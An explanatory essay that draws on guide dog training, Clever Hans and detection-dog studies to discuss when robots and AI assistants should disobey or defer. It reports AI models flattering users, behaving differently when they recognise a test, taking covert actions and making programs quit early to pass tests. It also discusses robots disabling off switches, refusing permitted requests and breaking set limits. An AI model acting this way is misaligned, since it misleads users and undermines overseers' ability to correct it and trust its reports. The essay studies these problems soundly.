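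Dogs can also apply what they have learned to new situations. Owners in the British study were impressed that their dogs could find doors, bins and shop counters in places they had never visited. A dog that can recognise a new door can probably recognise a new kind of van. It may recognise many hazards by their appearance alone, without understanding why they are dangerous.

Whether a guide dog understands danger or has only learned to refuse at certain sights matters when the hazard is new. It makes little difference at an ordinary crossing, as long as the dog stays put. A dog that understands danger might refuse to approach a fallen power line the first time it sees one, but a dog that has learned a set of sights will refuse only if the power line resembles one of them, so the school has to think of each kind of hazard in advance. A handler who doesn't know which is true should take every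 refusal seriously but not treat the dog's willingness to walk on as proof that the way is safe.

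## Formal models of when an assistant should disobey

A guide dog school can teach a dog to refuse commands without knowing how the dog reaches its decision. Engineers who want a robot to refuse commands have to specify what it should check and when its judgment should override the handler's. Some researchers have broken this decision into steps, while others have modeled it as a game with payoffs to calculate when a refusal helps.

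### Five steps at one crossing

*The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposed building a robot that could match or surpass a guide dog. In its main example, a blind handler wants to cross a road and doesn't know that a car is coming. The robot hesitates, and the handler says "hop up", a common command for getting a stalled guide dog to move. The robot should then go through five steps.

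1. **Standing objectives.** The robot must keep the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what the handler wants now, which is to reach a destination across the road.
3. **Plan recognition.** It works out how the handler means to get there. There may be several crossings nearby, and the handler has chosen this one.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares the plan with its standing objectives and finds that walking forward now would put the handler in front of the car.
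5. **Mediation.** It decides what to do about the conflict. It could wait for the car to pass or lead the handler to another crossing.

Steps 2 and 3 distinguish this process from an emergency brake. Mirsky and Stone don't count a smart wheelchair that refuses to drive into a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it can do this without inferring where its user is going. A robot that infers the destination can suggest another route, but it can also infer the wrong one, like the guide dogs that headed for a familiar grocery store.

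Unlike a dog, a robot can ask the handler what they want or warn them about a car. Mirsky and Stone suggest measuring how many conflicts the robot settles by talking, without disobeying. If talking fails, they want the robot to be able to hold the handler back physically, using more force when a car is passing than when the handler drifts towards the edge of the pavement. They accept that designers become accountable for the consequences once a robot can override its handler.

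The outcome depends heavily on which standing objectives the designers choose. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applies the same five steps to a robot in a care home for the elderly. A man named Mohammed asks the robot to fetch his bag, which contains a cigarette. The robot overrides the request because fetching the bag conflicts with its health objective. Refusing to cross protects the blind handler from a car the handler doesn't know about. But Mohammed presumably knows about the cigarette, so the robot's refusal replaces his choice with the designers' view of what is good for him.

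Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that people should be able to overrule a machine's refusal if it protects only them and they accept liability. They would not allow this when the command endangers bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk.

Their treatment of the robot guide dog is inconsistent. They first place it among cases where the user should have no choice, but their general rule would let the handler overrule it. One way to resolve this is to consider what the handler knows. A person who says "hop up" without knowing about the car hasn't accepted any risk, so the robot should at least explain the danger before it lets the handler overrule it. Slavkovik and colleagues already require a machine to give reasons whenever it refuses.

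### How disobedience changes with autonomy

An assistant that makes more decisions alone also has more ways to disobey. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes this with a scale modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does by itself | How it might disobey |
|---|---|---|
| L0: none | A factory arm repeats a fixed set of motions | It can't disobey on purpose, though a faulty motor may make it seem to |
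| L1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It makes a correction that the user did not request |
| L2: occasional | A robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles | It refuses to go on when a small animal is in its path |
| L3: limited | A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if something unexpected happens | It pauses the surgeon's own stitching when it detects bleeding |
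| L4: full, within constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fenced area | It breaks through the fence to take explosives away from a fire |
| L5: full | A farm management system makes all the decisions about crops | It switches the farm to a plant outside its original mission |

Mirsky places a guide dog's refusal to cross at L2. When the dog pulls its handler around an obstacle, it reaches L3, because it briefly controls where they both go.

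The scale is less clear at L1 than it looks. Mirsky writes that the user still decides whether to accept a correction, but gives the example of a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This overrides the user's decision, which is fairly serious if the user had a legal reason for the wording.

The top two levels have a deeper problem. Up to L3, the agent may refuse a command or temporarily take over a task, but only within limits people have set. At L4, it disobeys by breaking those limits. A supervisor can leave the warehouse robot alone because the fence limits what it can do. If the robot may decide when the fence applies, the supervisor must again predict its decisions, including what it will do when a smoke detector is faulty.

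Designers could write exceptions in advance, such as allowing the robot to leave the fenced area during a fire. But a robot that used such an exception would be following a more detailed rule, not disobeying.

L5 also conflicts with Mirsky's own definitions. Every agent above L0 is supposed to stay committed to a persistent mission, yet disobedience at L5 means rejecting the mission. Mirsky recommends that researchers begin with agents that share their human partners' objectives, have clearly defined boundaries and remain under their designers' ultimate control. An agent that breaks its boundaries or abandons its mission doesn't meet those conditions. Mirsky also warns that people could get around an agent's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey. The scale is therefore most useful up to L3, which is also as far as the guide dog examples go.

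### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a handler and guide dog as the two players in a game. The leader (the handler) proposes an action. The follower (the dog) either obeys, and the action happens, or disobeys, and both stay where they are.

An action can reach the goal, harm the leader, or be neutral. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but can't tell harmful actions from neutral ones. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or suffers harm.

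| Proposed action | Leader's payoff if the follower obeys | Follower's payoff for obeying | Follower's payoff for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harms the leader | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When the game lasts only one step, the follower should refuse harmful actions and obey all others. If an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader proposes it and receives 1, while the follower receives 0. If no such action is available, the leader receives 0 whatever they propose.

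The paper contradicts itself about neutral actions in the one-step game. In one sentence the follower disobeys them, but in the formula after it the follower obeys. The formula must be right, because the follower loses a point by refusing a neutral action, and the paper's conclusion is consistent with the formula.

In a longer game, the pair can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. For example, suppose a handler is on a traffic island with constant traffic on both sides. They can walk up and down the island, but the robot refuses every attempt to leave it, so they stay safe but never reach their destination.

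The follower benefits from this because it earns a point for each harmful action it blocks. Hornig and Mirsky recognise that the follower would prefer to be in a trap. But they argue that the leader can keep proposing an action that reaches the goal, and the follower will obey because it loses a point each time it refuses. They conclude that the pair will reach the goal whenever a safe route exists.

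This reply works if the goal is one action away, but it is less convincing earlier in the journey. Suppose the handler is at a junction of three streets. Two are dangerous, and the third leads safely to a corner from which they can reach the goal. The handler can't tell the streets apart and picks one at random each time. A follower that obeys the safe command earns an average of 2 points for blocking dangerous commands before the handler chooses the safe street. A follower that refuses all three earns an average of one point for every three commands and can continue indefinitely. After more than six commands, it is ahead on average, so the payoffs reward the follower for keeping the handler near danger.

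Designers could avoid this by giving the follower no reward for blocking harm but keeping the penalties. It would still refuse harmful actions and carry out neutral ones to avoid losing a point. It would also still need no reward for reaching the goal, which Hornig and Mirsky consider an advantage.

In the game, the follower also never makes a mistake, and nothing changes unless the follower obeys. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge both limits. Waiting therefore never helps in the game, whereas at a real crossing the car passes and the robot can set off. Disobeying also always keeps the leader safe in the game, but a guide that stops in the middle of a road may leave its handler in danger.

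Real robots can get stuck even when there is a way forward. *Beyond Omakase* (Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot leaves so much room around each pedestrian that it rules out every path through a crowd. This excessive caution has the same effect as a safety trap.

### When some refusals are mistaken

A robot that sometimes misjudges danger can still be worth having, depending on how often it is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

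Suppose that 1% of a handler's commands are unsafe. The robot refuses 95% of the unsafe commands and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. A harmful accident costs 1,000 units, and an unnecessary delay costs 1. For an average command:

- The harm avoided is 0.01 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 9.5.
- The cost of false refusals is 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

The robot's refusals are clearly worthwhile, even though about 84% of them are false. But if the harm is only 5 units, the benefit falls to 0.01 × 0.95 × 5 = 0.0475, slightly less than the loss from the delays. With these error rates, refusing is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a delay. Being hit by a car easily meets that condition, but stepping in a puddle may not, so a robot that refused to walk through puddles would probably be a nuisance.

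The calculation assumes that the handler behaves the same way with or without the robot. A handler who trusts the robot may listen to traffic less carefully and give more unsafe commands. When the loss from an accident is set at 1,000, the rate of unsafe commands would have to rise from 1% to about 20% before the robot's missed refusals and delays cancelled out its benefit. This wide margin would shrink if the robot tended to miss the same dangers as the handler, such as a fast electric car.

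### An assistant that gains by deferring

An assistant that is unsure what the human wants may do best to let the human decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this with a robot that people can switch off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The researchers asked whether a robot would still have that reason if it wanted what is best for the human but wasn't sure what that is.

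The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or forbid it. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which is true.

- If the robot acts, the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it waits, the human allows the action only when it is good, so the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

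Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the human's decision gives the robot information that it lacks.

Human mistakes reduce the benefit of waiting. In this example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e on average, so it is still the best option if the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 9.7 on average, and waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

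A confident robot has little reason to defer to an unreliable person, and sometimes it shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. The car shouldn't give the child an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving.

Making robots very unsure of what people want isn't enough to solve this. Such a robot would struggle to find a useful action to propose, and the loss would be greater if it had many actions to choose from. The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that could learn from other sources might have a reason to disable its switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

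Deferring helps only if the human knows something that the robot doesn't. If the human in the example had only the same 60% estimate, they would always stop the action, and waiting would be worth 0, the same as switching off. A blind handler who hasn't heard a car is in an even worse position, because they know less about the danger than their guide dog does.

### When the assistant misunderstands what people want

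An assistant can be sure of what a person wants and still be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from their orders. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own wishes, a robot with an accurate model of the person does better on average than one that always obeys. It must sometimes disobey to do so, because a robot that follows every order can't do better than the person's own decisions.

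However, the result can reverse when the model leaves something out. A robot guide might take account of distance and traffic but not of noise. If its handler chooses a longer, quieter street because they find their way by sound, the robot may treat the choice as a mistake and try to correct it.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues had robots learn which of ten features of an action mattered to a person. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less often than they should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the obedient robot. Designers should therefore err toward including too many features rather than too few.

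A robot can also look for signs that its model is incomplete. It obeys its first ten orders and, for each one separately, checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain that order. With a good model, it should nearly always find an explanation. If it often fails to, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

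Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should, for now, err on the side of obedience. This is sensible advice about preferences, which a person usually knows best, but it doesn't apply as well to physical dangers the person can't perceive. A robot guide could reasonably follow its handler's choice of street and still refuse to step in front of a car.

### Who should yield

These models lead to seemingly opposite advice about obedience because they are based on different assumptions about who knows what. In the Intelligent Disobedience Game, the follower can see dangers that the leader can't, so the leader should accept its refusals. In the off-switch game, the human knows whether the action is good, so the robot should wait for the human to decide.

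Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that if one partner knows everything relevant that the other knows, the first can decide alone without making the result worse. In most partnerships, each side knows something the other doesn't, and the best arrangement is harder to find.

In one example, an AI assistant helps a person delete files. The person's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

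| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average of 1. The person can't see the code, so they give an answer that suits new code but is wrong for old code. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

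This example assumes that asking takes no time or effort and that the person always makes the best choice with the information they have. It shows why a rule to ask every time can make the result worse. Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can mean the assistant should defer less often, so designers can't assume that an assistant should always defer more to a better-informed person.

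Even when the assistant knows about a danger, its warning may not change what the human does. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket that the human operator can't see. The grasp is worth an average of +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't.

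Before the robot says anything, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsafe. The expected value of the grasp is 0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49, so the operator would allow it. If the operator would still allow the grasp after the robot asked for a check, asking would only lose time (worth 100 points in the example), so the robot doesn't ask and the stack falls.

The problem disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator then treats the question as a warning and stops the grasp. In the example, this makes the average result 96 points higher than if the robot never asks. Tong also shows that the operator can learn over repeated rounds what the robot's questions mean.

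False alarms make such warnings less useful, but how much less depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with an unnecessary stop. Tong's operator should stop the warehouse robot's grasp if the chance of a hazard is above about 34%. In the earlier example of the robot guide, only about 16% of refusals were justified. A warning that unreliable wouldn't be enough to stop the warehouse robot, but a blind handler should still wait, because in that example an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a delay.

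### How much control blind people want over a robot guide

A blind person may want to make a decision even when a robot could make it well. Kamikubo and colleagues tested this with 13 blind participants at a busy museum in Japan. The participants walked four routes with a suitcase-shaped robot that could navigate by itself but often stopped in crowds. They could switch freely between three ways of working with it:

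- In "omakase" mode, named after the Japanese word for leaving a decision to someone else, they simply followed the robot.
- In "monitor" mode, they asked what was happening around them.
- In "boss" mode, they gave the robot commands or spoke to bystanders themselves.

Nine of the 13 participants agreed that they wanted to follow the robot, given what it could do at the time. All 13 wanted to be able to ask for information and give commands.

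After asking for information, participants usually took charge if people were standing in the way (89% of the time), but went back to following the robot if people were walking past (79%), since the path would soon clear. Ten of the 13 participants preferred to lead when someone had to ask bystanders a question. Some doubted that the robot would understand the answer.

The setting probably encouraged participants to take control. On every route, two actors completely blocked the robot's path, so anyone who just followed the robot would have been stuck. The researchers had also explained the modes and suggested commands beforehand, and an experimenter answered questions on the robot's behalf, perhaps better than its software could have. The study didn't test whether participants would accept a robot that refused a dangerous command.

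People's preferences may also change with practice. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six participants use a similar robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, participants could speak to people themselves or press a button to have the robot say "excuse me". Three let the robot speak most of the time from the start. One went from letting it speak 20% of the time in the first week to 100% in the second and third, and another went from never to 55%. The sixth let the robot speak more often in the second week but then mostly returned to speaking for himself.

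Several participants said that the robot's voice carried better in a noisy crowd. With only six people, the study can't show how common such changes are, but it suggests that a robot guide shouldn't fix the division of work on the first day.

The participants also learned when not to step in. One noticed that when the robot backed up a little and turned one way and then another, it was looking for a path, so she waited. Hata and colleagues recommend making the robot's progress easier to recognise, so that users can tell whether it is still searching or needs their help.

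## Training and testing before control is shared

Designers can specify what a robot guide checks before crossing a road, but a trainer can't do the same with a dog. A dog learns from whatever reliably comes before a reward or something unpleasant. With a sighted trainer, this may be the trainer's own behaviour. If the trainer slows down before every kerb, the dog may stop perfectly in training and later walk a blind handler into the road.

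### Learning to watch the street, not the instructor

The Seeing Eye had rules against this by the 1930s. Pemberton found them in Humphrey's lectures to its instructors, which fill 20 volumes.

Before teaching the dog anything about guiding, the instructor spent its first week feeding it, cleaning it and playing with it so that his voice and touch would work as rewards. Humphrey warned instructors not to let their praise become automatic, because the dog would notice that they didn't mean it. After correcting a dog, instructors gave it an easy task so that they could praise it again.

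New guide dog instructors wore a blindfold 24 hours a day for the first month of their own training. They learned how a dog's signals feel through the harness and how a blind person reacts when something goes wrong. Then they took the blindfold off and had to keep moving as if they still wore it.

The hardest rule for the instructor was that he must not prevent a mistake that only a sighted person could see coming. He had to stumble if the dog walked off a kerb without stopping. If it passed too close to a pedestrian, he had to collide with them, which Humphrey called "taking a bump".

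If an instructor training a guide dog turned his shoulder to avoid a pedestrian, the tension on the harness would change. The dog could then learn to move over in response to that change, a cue that a blind handler unaware of the pedestrian would never give. If the instructor instead walked on and collided with the pedestrian, the dog had only the pedestrian to respond to, and it learned that passing too close has an unpleasant result.

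The instructor must also wait for the pull of the harness, because an instructor who has seen that the road is clear tends to step off a moment early, which gives the dog a cue.

Humphrey found similar problems in much smaller habits.

| What a sighted instructor tends to do | What the dog might learn | What Humphrey required |
|---|---|---|
| Slows slightly before a kerb or steps | To stop when the person slows | An even pace right up to the edge |
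| Pulls a little harder on the harness near an obstacle | To hesitate when the tension rises | The steady, firmer tension of a blind handler |
| Turns his head to look around | To go where the head turns | Head and shoulders straight, moving only the eyes |
| Reaches straight for the dog to stroke it | To expect a hand that always finds it | Groping for the dog, as a blind person would |
| Walks over to a dog that stops short when called | That coming close is enough | A dog that comes until it touches his left leg |

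Pemberton reports these only as instructions, with no comparison to dogs trained without them. But later research on detection dogs, which search for drugs or explosives, gives good reason to take the problem seriously. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* notes that dogs often follow a human cue even when it contradicts what they perceive. It also describes handlers who hurry past places they believe are empty and linger where they know something is hidden, much like an instructor slowing down at a kerb.

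### From instructor to handler

The trained dog then had to start working for a stranger. The school chose each handler's dog before the handler arrived. The handler spent two days learning how to treat a dog, then knelt and waited for the dog to approach. That night the dog, which had always slept in a kennel, slept in the handler's room.

The instructor now had to become unimportant to the dog. He stopped touching it and speaking to it, and on walks he stayed where the handler blocked the dog's view of him. When he wanted the handler to praise or correct the dog, he used agreed phrases such as "thank your dog", which meant nothing to the dog. Humphrey warned that otherwise the dog would look past the blind handler to the instructor for its cues. Such a dog might do well on every training walk but fail on its first walk without the instructor.

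A change of handler can be difficult for other working dogs too. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs found a smaller share of their targets with a second handler than with the first (p = 0.045), and three of them didn't work for the second handler. A handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* pointed out that a dog, unlike a gun, doesn't work the same way for everyone.

After a month together, the handler and dog took a joint test. If they were safe, they went home. Passing showed only that this pair was safe at that time, and the handler still had to send the instructor a report every month. Humphrey expected new problems at home, where a handler who had grown fond of the dog might stop correcting its mistakes and friends might distract the dog. The school could then retrain either partner or retire the dog, as it could after an accident.

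### Why partnerships fail today

Guide dog schools now rely more on rewards, especially food. To teach a dog about traffic, an instructor may have a colleague drive a car across the team's path at a planned moment, then reward the dog for stopping or backing away.

Training a guide dog in New Zealand takes about two years and costs at least 50,000 New Zealand dollars, according to *Handlers' Expectations and Perceived Compatibility regarding the Partnership* (Lloyd, Budge and Stafford, 2021). Commonly cited figures for the share of dogs that qualify range from about half to three-quarters, partly because schools start counting at different ages. The British charity Guide Dogs assesses dogs on traffic, distraction, confidence and stress, among other things, and withdraws some for problems such as fear of particular objects. Craigon and colleagues found that consistent behaviour mattered a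 great deal to owners but was not a priority in these assessments.

Even a qualified dog may not suit its handler. *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* (Lloyd, Budge and colleagues, 2016) covers 118 partnerships described by 50 people. Handlers had returned 43 of the dogs before retirement age, 26 because of the dog's behaviour, 14 because of its health and three for reasons to do with the handler. These returns made up more than half of the 79 partnerships that had ended. That share overstates the risk for a new team because it leaves out the 39 partnerships that were still going, some of which would last until the dog retired.

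Handlers considered 20 of the 43 returned dogs to have been good matches, and most of those went back because they fell ill. Eight people had kept a dog they considered a bad match, some because they were attached to it. One of the eight had never had another dog to compare it with.

Badly matched dogs were most often returned after three months, and all but one of the returns happened within two years. A one-month course would miss many of these problems, so The Seeing Eye's monthly reports look like a sensible precaution.

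The 2021 study suggests that handlers judge a match more by safety and control than by emotional compatibility. It compared 37 people who considered their first dog a good match with eight who didn't. On a ten-point scale, the groups differed by 5.24 points on how safe they felt with the dog, by 3.78 on how well they could control it, and by much less on emotional compatibility. The second group is small, but it seems that people can love a dog without feeling safe with it.

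The same dog can also fail with one person and succeed with another, which a school would miss if it tested only the dog. Twenty of the 118 dogs had already worked for someone else, and 15 of them eventually did well with a new handler. Four of those 15 had failed with a different new handler in between.

### The horse that read its examiners

A German horse called Clever Hans passed many tests without having the ability they were supposed to measure. In the early 1900s his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums and other questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that he tested the horse by having him tap the number on a card. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody present did.

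Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests where he could see the questioner and 6% of those where he couldn't. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans started to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads very slightly without meaning to, and he stopped.

A slightly worse experiment would have missed this. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peeked around them. If Pfungst had counted those tests as blind, Hans's blind score would have been about 53%, and people could have concluded that he didn't need to see anyone.

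### Eighteen dogs in a church

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether something similar happens with working dogs. The study involved 18 handlers with dogs trained to find drugs, explosives or both, and the searches took place in a church. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) describes the procedure in detail.

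Each team made eight short searches, two in each of four conditions:

- a room with nothing added
- a room with a piece of red paper that, the handlers were falsely told, marked the location of a scent
- a room with hidden sausages or tennis balls, to attract the dog
- a room with the red paper placed at the sausages or balls

None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was a mistake. The handler called out each alert, and an observer who didn't know the condition wrote down the alert's location.

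The teams alerted 225 times. According to Erowid's *False Alerts*, only 21 of the 144 searches had no alerts. One team seems to have correctly given no alerts in all eight of its searches, which leaves 13 searches without alerts among the other 17 teams.

The average number of alerts didn't differ between the four conditions. But clean searches were more common in rooms without paper, and in rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere. The paper also influenced the location of alerts more than the sausages and balls did.

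The locations of the alerts are better evidence of the handlers' influence than the best-known result, the total of 225. The researchers wanted handlers to believe that every room contained a target, so the study had no condition in which handlers expected to find nothing. The total therefore can't show how many alerts the handlers' expectations caused. But the paper markers meant nothing to the dogs, so the cluster of alerts around them must have come from the handlers somehow.

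Ensminger and Papet's main criticism concerns leftover smells. To keep up the deception, an experimenter carried marijuana and gunpowder into all four rooms at the start of each day and briefly set them down by the door. The gunpowder alone weighed about 170 grams, and the researchers included no room known to be free of the smell. According to the original study, no dog alerted around the door where the containers had stood. A lingering smell could account for some of the false alerts, but it doesn't explain why the dogs alerted at the paper.

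The lack of video is a more serious problem because two different mistakes could explain the results. A handler who expected drugs might have stared at the paper or tightened the leash, and the dog might have responded to that cue, as Clever Hans did. Or the dog might have done nothing special and the handler called an alert anyway. Either mistake could lead police to search an innocent person's car.

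Many handlers were angry. KUNR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) reports that they felt tricked and wouldn't cooperate with Lit on further research, and that Lit called the study "a real career-ender".

*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) was a follow-up study that used video. Twenty professional teams and 39 sport teams searched three areas, the last of which was empty. Half the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets in total, but this made no significant difference to false alerts. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert. Of the eight sport handlers who knew there were only two targets and had found both, two still called an alert there.

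This doesn't contradict the church experiment. DeChant and colleagues didn't point handlers to a particular spot, and both groups later reported similar expectations about the last area, so the information may not have changed what they believed. The videos also showed that when professional teams missed a target, the dog had sniffed at it for 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby, so some of these dogs had probably noticed something that their handlers failed to recognise.

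### Tests without an answer to read

One remedy is to test teams when nobody in the room, including the handler and the examiner, knows where the drugs are. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, rolls dice to choose the hiding places for certification tests. Sometimes this results in several searches in a row with no drugs to find. Helfers told the American public radio network NPR, in a report that KUNR republished, that some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers didn't trust their dogs and kept searching until they thought they saw an alert.

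Keeping the answer from handlers isn't always enough, because they may still guess it. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula*, a dog searched for places where adders spend the winter. In one search meant to be double-blind, the handler knew about earlier surveys and unintentionally steered the dog to the right place, so its correct answer was not evidence that it could smell adders. An explosives trial, *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, went further and had handlers turn their backs until a light showed whether the dog was right.

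An alert that only reflects the handler's suspicion adds no evidence about what is in the car. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington State, told NPR that the dogs alert about 99% of the time because officers already know what is in the car. He may be right about those cars, but if a dog alerted to 99% of all cars regardless of their contents, an officer who was 60% sure that a car held contraband before the alert should still be 60% sure after it.

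### AI models that agree too easily

An AI model can also learn to give answers its examiners like. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers or collect ratings from users, then train the model to give answers that score well. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the training rewards agreement, just as Hans got a piece of carrot for stopping when the questioner's head moved.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery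 and released the update anyway.

Researchers can look for this the way Pfungst did, by keeping the question the same and changing what the questioner reveals. Fanous and colleagues did this in 2025 by asking three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputing their answers. In about 15% of cases, a model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. In about 44%, it moved from a wrong answer to a correct one, so changing a disputed answer isn't always a fault. But a user who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell which has happened.

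Users may prefer models that flatter them. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use such a model again. A developer who relies on user ratings therefore rewards the model for flattery, much like an instructor who rewards the dog for watching him.

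### AI models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, like a guide dog that stops at kerbs only when the instructor is nearby. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people.

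There is evidence that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it took fewer covert actions when it reasoned this way. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

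Anthropic tried to remove the cue from inside the model. In its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the output sometimes included remarks that the model seemed to be in a test. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, and in some cases the model behaved worse. This is a bit like fitting Hans with blinders, though it is harder to be sure that the suppression fully blocks the cue.

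Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are out of date. But the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

One response is to make tests more like real work. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers took past conversations with ChatGPT, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The model judged these conversations to be tests much less often than it did artificial scenarios. This method works best for ordinary conversations. It is harder to use with an agent that acts over several hours, because the tester also has to imitate the files, programs and people the agent interacts with.

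### Has anyone tried taking the bump?

For an AI model, taking the bump would mean that raters act on an answer and see what happens before they rate it. If they rate it without acting on it, they teach the model to avoid mistakes they can spot, but when they miss a mistake and like the answer, they teach it that the mistake was fine.

Liang and colleagues tried a version of this in 2025 with an AI shopping assistant. When simulated customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, it learned to make products sound suitable whether or not they were. The researchers then delayed the rating until the customer had seen how the purchase turned out. This made the assistant more truthful, and real people who used it were more satisfied and more likely to get what they wanted. The result is encouraging, but the consequences during training were simulated, and the shopping task was much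 simpler than the work a coding agent does over several hours.

Coding agents already face some consequences of their mistakes in training. Developers run the agents' programs and reward the agents if the tests pass, so an agent can learn that its code fails without anyone having to notice the mistake. But an agent can also learn to treat the test as a cue, doing whatever makes it pass instead of writing a program that works. In 2025, OpenAI researchers caught a model making programs quit early so that the tests would count as passed.

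Some consequences are also too harmful to allow in training. An instructor can stumble off a kerb but can't let a car hit him, so traffic training needs a driver who will brake. Similarly, a developer wouldn't let a coding agent delete a company's real customer records to train it. The developer could give it a copy of the database, say nothing when it deletes the old records, and let the next billing run fail. That would come close to Humphrey's rule, as long as the agent can't tell it's working on a copy.

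## Approval, interruption and refusal in the supervision of AI agents

Developers who use a coding agent have to decide how closely to supervise it. A developer moving a billing program to a new database, for example, could approve each command before it runs, set limits in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the result at the end. Most developers seem to combine these methods, and with experience they tend to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. It is less clear whether they have learned when to step in or are just watching less closely.

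### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | How the user steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request or makes suggestions | Directs the whole job |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and does part of the work | Edits the plan, or takes over the agent's part at any time |
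| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects |
| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

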